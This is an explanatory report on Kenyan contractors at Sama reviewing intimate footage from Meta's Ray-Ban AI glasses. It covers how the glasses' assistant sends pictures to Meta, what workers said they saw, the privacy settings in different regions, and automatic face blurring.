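# Human review of Meta Ray-Ban glasses footage by contractors in Kenya

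## The glasses, their AI assistant and the people who label its data

On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi, Kenya, were viewing and labelling intimate recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The workers, employed by Meta contractor Sama, described footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and of bank cards in plain view. Fortune (2026) reported that a federal lawsuit in the United States quickly followed.

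### The product and its makers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, a Franco-Italian eyewear group whose brands include Ray-Ban and Oakley. They look like ordinary glasses, but the frame holds a forward-facing camera, microphones and open-ear speakers, which play sound without covering the ear. Wearers use them to take photos and video, make calls, listen to music, translate conversations and ask an AI assistant questions, according to ITWeb's *Meta AI glasses enter South African market* (2026). They can also livestream to Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune (2026).

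Buyers need the Meta AI phone app to set up the glasses, and by default it imports the photos and videos they take, according to EFF, a US digital rights group. Meta (2026), in its answers to common questions about the glasses, says gallery pictures stay on the glasses until the owner imports them, and nobody else sees them unless the owner shares them. But an optional "cloud media" setting keeps copies on Meta's servers for 30 days, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*. Meta says it does not train AI on gallery pictures, whether the setting is on or off. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* traces the intimate footage to the AI assistant, which handles images differently from gallery pictures.

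The capture LED, a small white light on the front of the frame, alerts bystanders that the wearer may be recording them. It blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video. When Ray-Ban Meta replaced Ray-Ban Stories, Meta enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres and added a check that disables the camera if something covers it. Engadget describes a trade in accessories and drilling services that defeat the check for people who want to film covertly.

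Ray-Ban Stories came out in 2021 and Ray-Ban Meta, the product at the centre of the Swedish investigation, in 2023. The range has grown a good deal since, and the two companies' joint release, *EssilorLuxottica et Meta étendent l'accès à la catégorie des wearables* (2026), lists Oakley Meta for sport, Meta Ray-Ban Display with a screen in the lens, Ray-Ban Meta Optics for people who need prescription lenses, and a new, more affordable line called Meta Glasses. Meta designed that last line in-house, according to Eadicicco's *Meta is now designing its own, cheaper AI smart glasses* (2026). The cameras capture much of a room. ITWeb puts the field of view of one current sports model, the Oakley Meta Vanguard, at 122 degrees.

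Broadly, EssilorLuxottica is responsible for the eyewear and sells it through opticians and its own shops, while Meta runs the assistant and handles the data. Sunglass Hut's briefing for shop staff, *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, names Meta as the data controller, the term in European law for whoever decides why and how personal data is used. Meta has also bought a 3% stake in EssilorLuxottica for €3 billion, UploadVR reported.

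In February 2025 EssilorLuxottica said it had sold two million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in 2023 and 2024 combined. In 2025 alone it sold more than seven million AI glasses across its brands, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026).

Figures for 2026 are less certain. The research firm Omdia estimates that Meta shipped 3.4 million pairs in the first half of the year, 81.3% of a world market of 4.2 million that had grown 127% in twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds*. A rival firm, Counterpoint, puts the market's growth at 263%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Captures 94% of No-Display AI Glasses Shipments in First Half*. Omdia's numbers are also hard to reconcile with EssilorLuxottica's own. They imply a world market of under two million pairs in the first half of 2025, so more than five million of EssilorLuxottica's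 sales would have come in the second half, followed by a steep drop to 3.4 million. Counterpoint estimates that Meta's shipments of glasses without a display rose 22% between those two half-years. EssilorLuxottica could settle the matter but reports only a wider "wearables" category, which includes its Nuance Audio hearing products and brought in €486 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from €402 million a year before. Several million people own these glasses, but any more exact number for 2026 is an estimate.

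### What the assistant does with the camera

Meta AI is the assistant in the glasses. The wearer usually wakes it by saying "Hey Meta". Many requests, such as playing a song or sending a message, need only sound. For visual queries, the glasses also capture an image.

When a wearer in a restaurant abroad says "Hey Meta, translate this menu", the assistant determines from the wording that the request requires an image, and the glasses take a picture. EFF notes that none of the AI features run on the glasses themselves, so the glasses send the picture and the request to Meta's servers. A model there translates the menu, and the wearer hears the translation through the speakers. The picture never appears in the wearer's camera roll, according to Engadget, but Meta stores it.

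When Meta introduced visual queries in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the camera would take a picture. Late that year, Meta let the assistant infer from the question whether it needed an image. UploadVR considers this more natural to use but says it makes accidental activation far more likely.

A Live AI session can produce video, whereas an ordinary visual query produces a still image. The wearer says "Hey Meta, start live AI" and can then talk to the assistant without repeating the wake phrase. According to Meta's help page *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the camera and microphone stay "continuously active" until the wearer pauses or ends the session. The page's sample questions suggest that Meta expects people to use the feature while cooking a stew, looking at a landmark or decorating a living room for spring. Meta lists the feature as available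 in English, with a gradual release in the United States and Canada.

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) separates two uses of the camera, "active capture" for pictures the wearer means to keep and "AI features" for help in the moment. It reserves the capture LED for active capture, except on the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta, from 2023, whose hardware lights the LED for every use of the camera. Meta argues that people stop noticing a light that blinks all the time, and that a bystander has more reason to care about a photo the wearer may share than about a translated menu. The second reason is weak if Meta keeps the picture of the menu and a contractor may look at it, which is what Engadget describes.

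Other accounts contradict Meta's paper. UploadVR reported that the light comes on whenever the glasses capture imagery, and Sunglass Hut told its staff that the light stays on throughout a Live AI session. Meta's paper deserves the most weight on ordinary visual queries because it is the most specific of the three about them and comes from the manufacturer. The conflict over Live AI is harder to resolve, and the light may behave differently across models or software versions.

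### Labelling a living room

Data annotators label images, video, speech or text, or rate an AI's answers, so that developers can train or correct AI systems. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments* lists the tasks at Sama as drawing bounding boxes, labeling objects, checking transcriptions and doing quality assurance.

Suppose an image from the glasses shows a living room, and the wearer has asked what plants would go well in the corner. An annotator draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, tightly around each object that the project's instructions cover, and gives it a label such as sofa, lamp, rug, window or person. The software stores each box as four numbers, typically the position of its top left corner (across and down), its width and its height, all in pixels. The labels and numbers form a short table, in which one row might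 be "sofa, 120, 340, 600, 250".

To train a model, a developer gives it the image without the annotator's boxes and labels and has it produce its own. A program measures how much the two sets differ and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions with images of different rooms, the model can find a sofa in a room no annotator has labelled.

Testing uses the same kind of table, but for images the developer kept out of training. A common score for a box is "intersection over union", the area the model's box and the annotator's box share, divided by the total area the two cover. If the annotator's box around a sofa is 600 pixels wide and 250 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 150 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 450 × 250 pixels and together cover 750 × 250, so the score is 0.6. In many tests, any score above 0.5 counts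 as a correct detection.

Annotators may also trace an object's exact outline, which is more precise than drawing a rectangle but slower. For SAM 3, a Meta model that picks out objects in images, Meta built a system in which AI models propose outlines and human and AI annotators check and correct them, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. With any of these methods, annotators still see the rest of the image, so someone drawing a box around a sofa also sees anyone sitting on it.

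### Checking the assistant's answers

Sama's staff also reviewed the assistant's replies and its transcripts of what wearers said. In the living-room case, an annotator would see the wearer's question, the image and the assistant's reply, for instance that a fern would suit the corner, and judge whether the reply was accurate and useful. If the corner was dark and the assistant had recommended a plant that needs full sun, the annotator would mark the reply down. In another version of the task, annotators compare a recording with its transcript, because an assistant that transcribes a question incorrectly will answer the wrong question.

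According to UploadVR, contractors rate a portion of Meta AI's responses, and Meta uses the ratings to improve later ones. Rating exposes more about the wearer than labelling does, because a contractor grading an answer has to know what the wearer said and work out what they wanted, while one drawing boxes around furniture needs only the image.

Companies employ people for both jobs because a model needs a standard to learn from and be measured against, and human judgement is the standard for questions such as whether an answer is useful to the person who asked. Cost also matters, and UploadVR notes that the contractors work in countries where labour is cheap. The practice long predates the glasses. Amazon has contractors review exchanges with its Alexa assistant, and Google and Apple do the same for Gemini and Siri. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that reviewers were hearing bedside conversations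 from Amazon's Echo speakers, and The Guardian reported much the same about Siri. Apple then began asking users for permission first.

Researchers can also get footage from people other than customers. For *CRAG-MM* (2025), a test of how well AI systems answer questions about images, researchers recruited vendors to wear smart glasses in their daily lives and collected 6,200 first-person pictures, most of them apparently from Ray-Ban Meta. For *PerceptionLM* (2025), a research project on visual understanding, participants, who may or may not have been paid, wore smart glasses and asked questions aloud about what they saw. Afterwards they marked the stretch of video each question referred to and wrote the right answer. *S-EMBER* (2026) applies a similar idea to memory. Annotators watch Ray-Ban Meta videos, typically 5 to 20 minutes long, and pose questions at particular moments. Three people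 then answer each question at different lengths and mark the part of the video containing the evidence.

In the first two projects, the people wearing the glasses knew they were collecting data. Such projects struggle to capture the messiness of ordinary use. *CRAG-MM* had to request that 15% of its first-person pictures be dark, blurred, tilted, cut off or partly blocked. Customers take pictures like that without being asked, and they ask questions no researcher would think to script. That is probably much of the appeal of customer data to a company trying to improve an assistant.

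### Sama

Sama, also known as Samasource, is a San Francisco company that does this kind of work for other companies. Its services include labelling images, video and LiDAR data (laser measurements that many self-driving cars rely on) and checking the output of AI models, according to its profile on the jobs site Built In. It says it helps people on low incomes earn a living from digital work. Sama lists an office in a Nairobi business park on Mombasa Road, two in Uganda, and others in Montréal, The Hague and San José, Costa Rica. It labelled text for OpenAI in 2021 and moderated content for Facebook until 2023, when it turned to image and video annotation, according to The Decoder. It was a Meta subcontractor when the Swedish newspapers published their report. Meta has since ended the contract. This led to more than 1,000 job cuts, according to a headline carried by the Business & Human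 Rights Resource Centre.

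## The Swedish investigation and what annotators said they saw

Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom reported the story for the two Swedish newspapers, according to Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See While Using Meta’s AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces parts of their text in English. Lepapa, a freelance investigative reporter in Kenya, won the Media Council of Kenya's Journalist of the Year award and has investigated the country's surrogacy industry, according to a profile by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Nearly everything the public knows about the intimate footage comes from interviews by these three reporters, so its reliability depends on whom they spoke to and what they could check.

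### Whom the reporters interviewed

Reporters for the Swedish investigation interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at various levels of the company, according to Ars Technica's *Workers report watching Ray-Ban Meta-shot footage of people using the bathroom* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *Shocking! Meta Ray-Ban AI Smart Glasses Users Are Being Watched Having Sex*, puts the number at 32 and adds that nine of them annotated video, images and audio for Meta's AI systems.

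Nine is the more useful number for the claims about footage, because some of the people interviewed had worked on projects other than the glasses. They could describe life at Sama but may never have seen footage from the glasses. Even nine may be too high a count of those who had, since Meta's AI systems include much more than the glasses.

The reporters met at least one worker at the top of a Nairobi hotel. In the passage that Daring Fireball quotes, he is nervous and could lose everything if his employer found out he was there. All the workers spoke anonymously because, Kanchwala explains, they feared losing their jobs and income, which could force them back into poverty. They had also signed strict confidentiality agreements, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate*.

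According to Ars Technica, the reporters also interviewed former Meta employees in the United States who had watched live data annotation for several of the company's projects. The former employees said that sensitive data is not supposed to be used for AI training but can end up there anyway, Kanchwala writes, and that automatic face blurring sometimes fails. Their accounts are useful evidence because they come from Meta's side of the contract, but they concern how the system works. The descriptions of what the footage showed come from the workers in Nairobi.

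The newspapers did some checking of their own by visiting ten shops that sell the glasses and analysing the Meta AI app's network traffic. According to Ars Technica, the reporters said they did not gain access to the material that Sama's workers handle or to the area where they handle it. They therefore could not compare the workers' descriptions with the clips, and the newspapers published no clips.

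### What the workers described

"We see everything - from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker told the newspapers. The BBC repeated the quotation in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Kanchwala mentions flower pots and traffic signs as ordinary subjects of the job, and the workers came across the intimate scenes while labelling such material.

Several workers described nudity. One recounted clips of people coming out of the bathroom naked. Kanchwala says they were the wearers' partners and did not know the glasses were recording. The design of the glasses makes such exposure likely. The camera faces forward, so it records wearers only in a mirror, from the neck down, or after they have taken the glasses off. Most people in the footage will be bystanders, and at home these are usually partners, children or guests. Annotators can see them even if they never bought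 the glasses or accepted Meta's terms.

The man in the hotel described videos of people using the toilet or undressing. He did not think they were aware of the camera, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". He was inferring this from the footage, but for bathroom visits the inference seems sound, because few people would want such a recording.

The case that the wearer recorded by accident is weaker for sex, which some couples film on purpose. An employee told the reporters that there were sex scenes filmed with "someone" wearing the glasses, and called the material extremely sensitive for that reason. By Meta's account of gallery videos, an intentional recording should have stayed private unless the owner shared it. If the footage instead came through the assistant, the wearer had either asked Meta AI something during sex or set it off by accident. It is hard to see how the wearer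 would have expected a stranger in Nairobi to watch, and the wearer's partner had even less reason to expect it.

Other clips showed wearers watching pornography. Such footage may show only the screen, but it still reveals what the wearer watches in private, which blurring faces does not hide.

Workers said bank cards were sometimes visible by mistake. Fortune describes this category more broadly, as "sensitive financial documents". Unlike the other material, a card's details could be used by a dishonest reviewer. The name, number and expiry date are often all on one side, and someone who holds up a card to read it also shows it to the camera. In the reported accounts, no worker mentions theft or misuse.

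The last kind of material was transcripts. Annotators who checked them told the reporters that some conversations dealt with protests or crimes. According to Kanchwala, one said the exchanges went well beyond greetings and could include "very dark things". This testimony is less detailed than the testimony about video. It does not establish whether the wearers were confessing to something, asking the assistant a question or chatting with a friend while the microphone was on, a distinction that would matter a great deal to anyone who had been at one of those protests.

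Daring Fireball quotes the investigation as describing clips that could set off "enormous scandals" if they leaked. The employee who described the sex scenes said the clips' sensitivity was the reason for the cameras in Sama's office and the ban on bringing in phones.

### The glasses on the bedside table

The best-known scene in the investigation comes from a clip one worker described, in which the wearer sets the glasses on a bedside table and the camera keeps recording. His wife then walks in and undresses in front of it. TechCabal's retelling adds that she was "presumably unaware" of being watched.

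The clip suggests that she did not know she was being recorded. She was alone, and people do not generally think of unworn glasses on a table as a camera. The capture LED might have warned her, but it is small and may not have been lit.

Her husband's part is harder to judge. He may have left the camera running to film her, he may have started a recording or a session with the assistant and forgotten about it, or the glasses may have started recording without his asking. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) describes the man as "leaving his glasses recording", which could mean any of the three. If he filmed her on purpose, he wronged his wife before any contractor saw the clip, but if the camera started by itself, the fault lies with the product and he is a victim too. The annotator could not have known which it was, and perhaps not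 even that the two were married.

The most common explanation of how intimate material reached Sama also doesn't fit this scene well. UploadVR attributes the material to visual queries to Meta AI, some of them triggered by accident. That could easily explain a single image of a bathroom, but an ordinary visual query produces a still picture. A scene in which a man puts down his glasses and another person then comes in and undresses would take video to capture. The footage could have come from a Live AI session that the man forgot to end, or from an ordinary video that he later shared with Meta AI, knowingly or not.

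Fortune wrote that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. Even if the man had opted in, he would have agreed only for himself, and his wife had made no choice about the glasses.

### How much the testimony can bear

There are good reasons to believe the workers. Several of them described the same kinds of scene, and they took a real risk by talking, with no obvious way to profit from it. Their accounts also fit the work that Sama did for Meta. Former Meta employees confirmed that sensitive data can get into the process, and Meta accepts that contractors look at some of what people send to its assistant. Similar reports about Alexa and Siri appeared in 2019, and camera glasses will pick up more private moments than a smart speaker.

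However, readers have to take the witnesses on trust. The newspapers know who they are, but nobody else can check their jobs, ask them follow-up questions or tell what they saw themselves from what colleagues told them. Some may also have had grievances against Sama, which TechCabal notes has been accused of labour violations in the past. That would give them a motive to pick out the worst material, but it would affect the emphasis of their accounts more than the substance, since fabrication would require several people to invent similar scenes.

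Annotators may not know whether a clip came from a customer or from someone recruited to collect data, like the wearers in *CRAG-MM*. A recruit who forgot to switch off the camera could just as easily have recorded the bedside-table clip. This is speculation, and it is not needed to explain the clip, because Meta has admitted that contractors review customers' content. But a description of the clip cannot rule it out, and it would change who had a claim against Meta.

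The exact wording of the quotations deserves less weight than the scenes they describe, because Ars Technica worked from a machine translation of the Swedish report and the quotations vary between English versions. The man in the hotel speaks of someone "getting undressed" in Daring Fireball's extract and "undressing naked" in Kanchwala's article. That difference matters little, but wording could matter more in the bedside-table story, where "left the glasses recording" and "left the glasses, which were recording" suggest different things about the husband.

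The biggest gap in the investigation is how often annotators saw intimate material. It gives no count of intimate clips and no total number of clips reviewed. TechCabal says workers regularly came across sensitive material, but "regularly" could mean every hour or every month. The testimony is consistent with very different rates. As a made-up example, suppose each of the nine annotators handled 500 items a day and one item in 5,000 was intimate. Each would see one about every ten working days, and together they would see about 225 in a year of 250 working days. That could be enough for them to truthfully describe every scene in the investigation. If the rate were one in 50, each would see ten a day, and the published descriptions might be the same.

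Even a low rate would not make the problem small. With 200 annotators instead of nine, one item in 5,000 would still mean 20 intimate items every working day. It is unclear how many people at Sama handled footage from the glasses. The company said the end of its Meta contract affected 1,108 workers, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), but the contract also covered other annotation for Meta's AI. The nine interviewees are under 1% of that total, and they were not a random sample, since they were people willing to meet reporters in secret.

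Outlets in India, Kenya, Ghana, Britain and the United States covered the story within weeks. This coverage adds less evidence than its volume suggests, because the accounts by Kanchwala, TechCabal, Ars Technica and Fortune all draw their scenes from the same set of interviews. The BBC was careful to write that a worker had "reportedly" spoken of naked bodies. The American class action against Meta is not a second source either, because the complaint, according to Gizchina, relies on the press reports for the claim that private footage could reach contractors.

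### Meta's silence on the scenes, and the Guardian's investigation

Meta told The Telegraph that contractors sometimes review content people share and that this data is "first filtered to protect people's privacy", according to WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds*. But Kanchwala reported in early March that Meta had not directly addressed the claim that intimate footage was reaching annotators.

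According to Gizchina, Meta disputes the broader idea that it sends people's normal photos and videos away for review. That objection concerns which recordings reach contractors and does not deny what the workers saw in them. Sama's public statement also does not contradict their accounts. The company told the BBC that it had consistently met the security and quality standards its clients required, which could be true whether or not an annotator ever saw a naked person.

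Meta's silence counts a little in the workers' favour. Meta is better placed than anyone to know what it sent to Sama, and if it could show the scenes were invented, it would have good reason to do so, especially with a lawsuit under way. But companies tend to say little during litigation. To prove that no such clip existed, Meta would also have to search the material for nudity, and a convincing search might well require more people to look at it.

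The Guardian published its own investigation of the glasses and privacy on 6 August 2026. Gizchina credits it with revealing that human reviewers can see some images sent to Meta AI, which Meta had already conceded in the spring. Gizchina cites the Swedish newspapers and their interviews in Nairobi for what workers saw, but its link for the Swedish investigation leads to a post on X. It does not separate the Guardian's findings from theirs, so it is unclear from its article whether the Guardian found annotators of its own, saw any footage or learned how common the intimate material was. A month later, Fortune (2026) still attributed the allegations to the Swedish investigation and its interviews with Sama's workers.

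## How a recording gets from the glasses to a reviewer

Whether a picture from the glasses can reach a contractor depends mainly on why it was taken. A photo the wearer took to keep goes to the wearer's phone. If the picture was taken so that Meta AI could answer a question, it goes to Meta, which may show it to a reviewer.

### Photos and videos taken to keep

According to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*, importing a photo or video saves it to the phone's own photo app and removes it from the glasses. The glasses' phone app keeps a temporary copy, which it soon clears. By Meta's account, none of this involves the company's servers.

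According to Laptop Mag's *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier*, a Meta spokesperson said that taking a photo with the command "Hey Meta, take a picture" does not trigger data collection for training, but asking "Hey Meta, what kind of car is this?" does.

UploadVR says that neither Meta nor its subcontractors view photos and videos that wearers capture on purpose. Meta's current terms mostly support this, with exceptions. Under Meta's UK privacy policy for the glasses, in force since 12 October 2026, the company collects photos and videos when the wearer turns on cloud processing, uses Meta AI, or uploads them to a service such as Facebook or Instagram. Meta (2025) lists the same three cases in its US policy. An older video that a wearer picks from the gallery and submits to Meta AI is therefore in the same position as a picture taken for the assistant. Posting the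 video on Instagram exposes it to a different kind of human review because, according to Sunglass Hut, Meta uses people as well as software to enforce its rules on nudity and harassment.

MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta could use pictures sent for cloud processing to improve its products, but Meta denies this. The wording of the US policy supports Meta's denial. It lists cloud processing as a way of providing photo and video features, and its passage on improving products mentions only pictures from the use of Meta AI. But this policy supplements Meta's general privacy policy, so the omission does not rule out such use. UploadVR's rule holds for a photo that never leaves the phone and probably holds for one in cloud storage.

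### A question to the assistant, step by step

Suppose a wearer holds up a letter from the bank and asks, "Hey Meta, what does this say?" The table shows where the picture goes from there.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The glasses detect "Hey Meta", or the wearer holds the touchpad | Meta's documents |
| Capture | The camera takes a still picture, or video during Live AI | Meta's documents and press accounts |
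| Phone app | The app on the paired phone passes the picture on | Inference, supported by the reporters' test |
| Meta's servers | Meta receives the picture and stores it | Meta's documents; the reporters' test supports the transfer but not the storage |
| Automatic answer | An AI model reads the letter and replies | Meta's documents |
| Selection | Meta picks some exchanges for review | Meta confirms that it reviews some; its method is unknown |
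| Filter | Software obscures faces and other identifying details | Meta's statements |
| Contractor's screen | An annotator labels the picture or rates the answer | Meta's statements in general, workers' testimony for Nairobi |

The selection step is the hardest to observe from outside. Meta says only that it "sometimes" uses contractors. If Meta chose exchanges at random, reviewers would see intimate pictures about as often as the glasses send them. But in its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta writes that reviewers are particularly helpful with speech that machines are likely to misinterpret, which suggests a different method, at least for sound. If Meta also favours difficult images, accidental captures would be overrepresented, because a tilted view of a bathroom with no real question attached is hard to answer well. This is a guess, but it would help explain how a few annotators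 came across so many kinds of private scene.

Meta disclosed human review of these pictures before the Swedish investigation. Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues* quotes an FAQ for the visual query feature, then called Look and Ask, in which Meta wrote that it stored all photos processed with AI and would train on them with help from "trained reviewers". The US policy also allows Meta to share photos from these queries with third parties. The workers' accounts are the main evidence that the pictures then reach reviewers at Sama.

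### The newspapers' test

Reporters on the Swedish investigation also tested the glasses. They declined to share extra data with Meta, used the AI functions and analysed the app's network traffic. The AI functions did not work offline, and the app contacted servers in Denmark and in Luleå, in northern Sweden.

These results are good evidence that the assistant depends on cloud processing, even when the owner has refused extra data sharing. According to a Meta help page, the choice offered at setup covers "Additional Data", such as how often the owner uses the glasses and how well they perform, but not photos and videos. Declining it therefore could not keep a visual query off Meta's servers. This also undercuts Fortune's statement that the footage came from users who had opted into data sharing for AI training, unless using Meta AI counts as opting in.

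The test does not show that a person looked at the reporters' pictures. Phone traffic can reveal which servers an app contacts, but not whether Meta later copies a picture from one of those servers to a contractor's system, because that transfer does not involve the phone. Contact with a server in Luleå is therefore weak evidence of where a picture ends up, and it does not settle whether European footage reached Kenya. The reporters could have sent Meta AI a distinctive picture and asked an annotator to watch for it, but that annotator would have been very unlikely to see it.

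### How intimate material could get in

The simplest route begins when the wearer deliberately asks the assistant about something in front of the camera. Anyone who has the assistant read a bank letter or a prescription has sent Meta a picture of it. Engadget points out that this matters particularly for blind people and people with low vision, because Meta has promoted the glasses heavily to them and they may use the camera features more often. Deliberate questions could explain some of the bank cards and documents that annotators described, but they are unlikely to explain the footage of people undressing.

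A forgotten Live AI session, which could also explain the bedside-table clip, fits those scenes better. Someone might ask for help with a stew, put the glasses down in the bedroom and never say "Stop live AI". Meta lists the feature only for the United States and Canada, so most footage from forgotten sessions should come from there. An ordinary video that the wearer forgets to stop goes to the gallery instead, and Meta says no reviewer sees it unless the wearer submits it to the assistant or shares it in some other way.

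The third possibility is accidental activation. UploadVR thinks this became much more likely in late 2024, when the assistant began to infer whether a question needed the camera. The glasses may mishear part of a conversation as "Hey Meta" and take a picture because they treat the next words as a question about something in view. The assistant may also take a picture when the wearer deliberately asks it a question but wants only a spoken answer. For example, if someone getting dressed asks "Hey Meta, do I need a coat today?", the assistant might treat this as a question about clothes rather than the weather and photograph the bedroom.

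In its voice notice, Meta calls accidental voice recordings "false wakes" and says it deletes them within 90 days of detecting the error. It keeps other voice recordings and transcripts for up to a year. Meta may therefore keep a false wake as long as a real request if its systems don't detect the error. The notice sets no time limit for keeping pictures.

UploadVR explains how accidental pictures could reach reviewers. It did not trace any of the clips seen in Nairobi to a false wake, and it gives no figures for how often accidental captures happen.

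### What a wearer can switch off, delete or refuse

Wearers lost some control over this data in 2025 and regained part of it in 2026. MacRumors reported that Meta emailed owners in April 2025 to tell them camera use with Meta AI would stay on unless they turned off "Hey Meta". In the same email, Meta withdrew the option to refuse storage of voice recordings, though owners could still delete them afterwards.

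Meta's UK policy and its policy for the European region, in force since 5 March 2026, still let wearers choose whether their voice recordings are stored. Its Canadian policy, in force since 29 June 2026, follows the US rules.

| Data from Meta AI on the glasses | United States and Canada | United Kingdom | European region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Meta stores them by default; the wearer can delete them | The wearer chooses whether Meta stores them | The wearer chooses whether Meta stores them |
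| Text transcripts | Meta stores them by default to improve its products | Meta uses them to improve its products | Meta uses them to improve voice services, subject to the wearer's choice |
| Pictures and video | Meta may use them to improve its products and AI models | Meta may use them to improve its products and AI | The policy lists them for answering requests, but not for improving products |

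The European entry for pictures offers limited reassurance, because Sunglass Hut told its staff that Meta has used people's interactions with Meta AI in the EU to improve its AI since 27 May 2026. The year may be a mistake for 2025, because Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced notifications about AI training in April 2025. Sunglass Hut's examples of interactions are chat messages, questions and AI-generated images, so it is unclear whether pictures from the glasses count. The European policy also took effect six days after the Swedish investigation came out, so it doesn't show which rules covered the footage that annotators had already seen.

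The biggest change came in September 2026, when *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta would stop training on visual data from the glasses if the wearer opted out. The "Store visual data from AI experiences" setting controls storage, human review and training together, according to *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (The News International, 2026). *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, 2026) likewise says the setting affects whether workers can review photos and videos from the glasses. Wearers who never open the menu stay opted in. The setting's name suggests that it governs what Meta keeps after answering, so asking about a bank letter would still send the letter to Meta's servers, even after the wearer opts out.

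*If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reported in October that people in the UK and the EU can also object to certain uses of their data for AI training. Meta has provided a form for this in the EU since 2025 and says it honours the objections. Objecting to training does not necessarily prevent human review, since a company could have people check an assistant's answers without training a model on them. The right to object may also weaken. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU governments are backing changes that would make it conditional.

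Several older controls are still useful:

- Turning off "Hey Meta" disables the voice-activated assistant and so limits accidental triggers, as Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* recommends. The wearer can still take ordinary photos.
- Turning off cloud media keeps gallery pictures off Meta's servers unless the wearer shares them in some other way. The cost is losing features such as "Hey Meta, send a photo", according to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. Deleting a picture from the app's gallery to clear the cloud copy also deletes it from the phone.
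- The voice activity log, which Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* describes, holds stored recordings of requests. Owners can delete them there, including false wakes, and Meta says it then stops using them to improve its products.
- Wearers can delete transcripts of Live AI sessions under "Chats" in the app. Meta's instructions for this mention transcripts only, so deleting one may not delete the video.

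### "Cannot be turned off" and "choose to share"

In March 2026, The Decoder wrote that users could not turn the processing off, and UploadVR wrote that Meta AI had no opt-out from human review. Both reports seemed incompatible with Meta's position, as given by Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) in *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses*, that subcontractors reviewed only content that users chose to share.

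Much of the conflict is over the meaning of "share". Most people would use the word for sending a picture to a friend or posting it online, but Meta also uses it for asking the assistant about something in view. By that definition, a wearer who asked Meta AI to read a menu had chosen to share a picture of it, and one who never used the assistant had shared nothing. The critics were describing wearers who wanted to use the assistant, and who could not have a menu translated and also refuse review of the picture. Both accounts were largely accurate in March, but Meta's made the choice sound more specific than it was.

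UploadVR's statement is out of date because the September setting lets wearers use the assistant while refusing human review of their pictures. The Decoder's statement is still correct if "processing" means sending a picture to Meta's servers for an answer.

Meta's account is flawed because a wearer whose glasses misheard a remark did not choose to share anything. According to its voice notice, Meta stores sound from such mistakes. If the camera also fires, the same applies to the picture. The new setting does not fix this flaw. Opting out should now keep the picture from reviewers, but only for wearers who have found the setting. A partner who walks into the frame cannot opt out and depends on the wearer's choice.

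## The automatic privacy filter and its failures

Most wearers will probably never open the menu that lets them opt out, so once Meta picks one of their pictures for review, the privacy filter is their main remaining protection. According to UploadVR, Meta says it filters visual data before contractors see it, including by blurring faces and number plates. The filter matters even more to bystanders, who have no opt-out setting.

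In its 2025 paper on bystanders, Meta promised safeguards "like removing key identifiable information" for AI features that leave the capture LED off. For those features, the filter takes the place of the LED. In September 2026 a Meta spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, that the company takes steps to filter the data "to help remove identifying information". The word "help" makes this a weaker but probably more accurate promise. Meta has published no error rate for the filter and did not mention it in its July 2026 answers to common questions.

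Annotators in Nairobi told the Swedish newspapers that faces sometimes stayed visible. Help Net Security reports that former Meta employees said software blurs faces automatically, but one said the algorithms sometimes miss faces, particularly in difficult lighting. The claim that blurring sometimes fails has better support than most in the investigation, because people on both sides of the contract made it and it fits what researchers find when they test face detectors. Hong reports that the original complaint in the American class action includes the same claim, but the complaint draws on the same press coverage.

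### How automatic blurring works

Meta has not said what software the filter uses. The closest public example is EgoBlur, which *EgoBlur* (2023) introduced for Aria, Meta's research glasses. Meta has since released a second version, which is also meant for other head-mounted cameras (*Introducing EgoBlur Gen 2*). Like Meta's filter, EgoBlur targets faces and number plates, so it is a reasonable guide to how such a filter works. Meta may still use a different system for the consumer glasses, with better or worse results.

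Face-blurring software uses a detector, a model trained to find faces, to mark rectangles in an image that might contain one and give each a score between 0 and 1. The software then blurs the rectangles that score above a set threshold, usually with a margin around them. For example, in a picture of two people in a kitchen, one facing the camera and the other half turned away in a dark corner, the detector might score the first face 0.97, the second 0.62 and a round wall clock 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 would blur both faces and the clock. A threshold of 0.9 would blur only the first face, so the reviewer would see the face of the person in the corner.

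Recall is the share of real faces that the software detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real faces. In the kitchen, a threshold of 0.9 gives 50% recall and 100% precision, while 0.5 gives 100% recall and 67% precision. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision.

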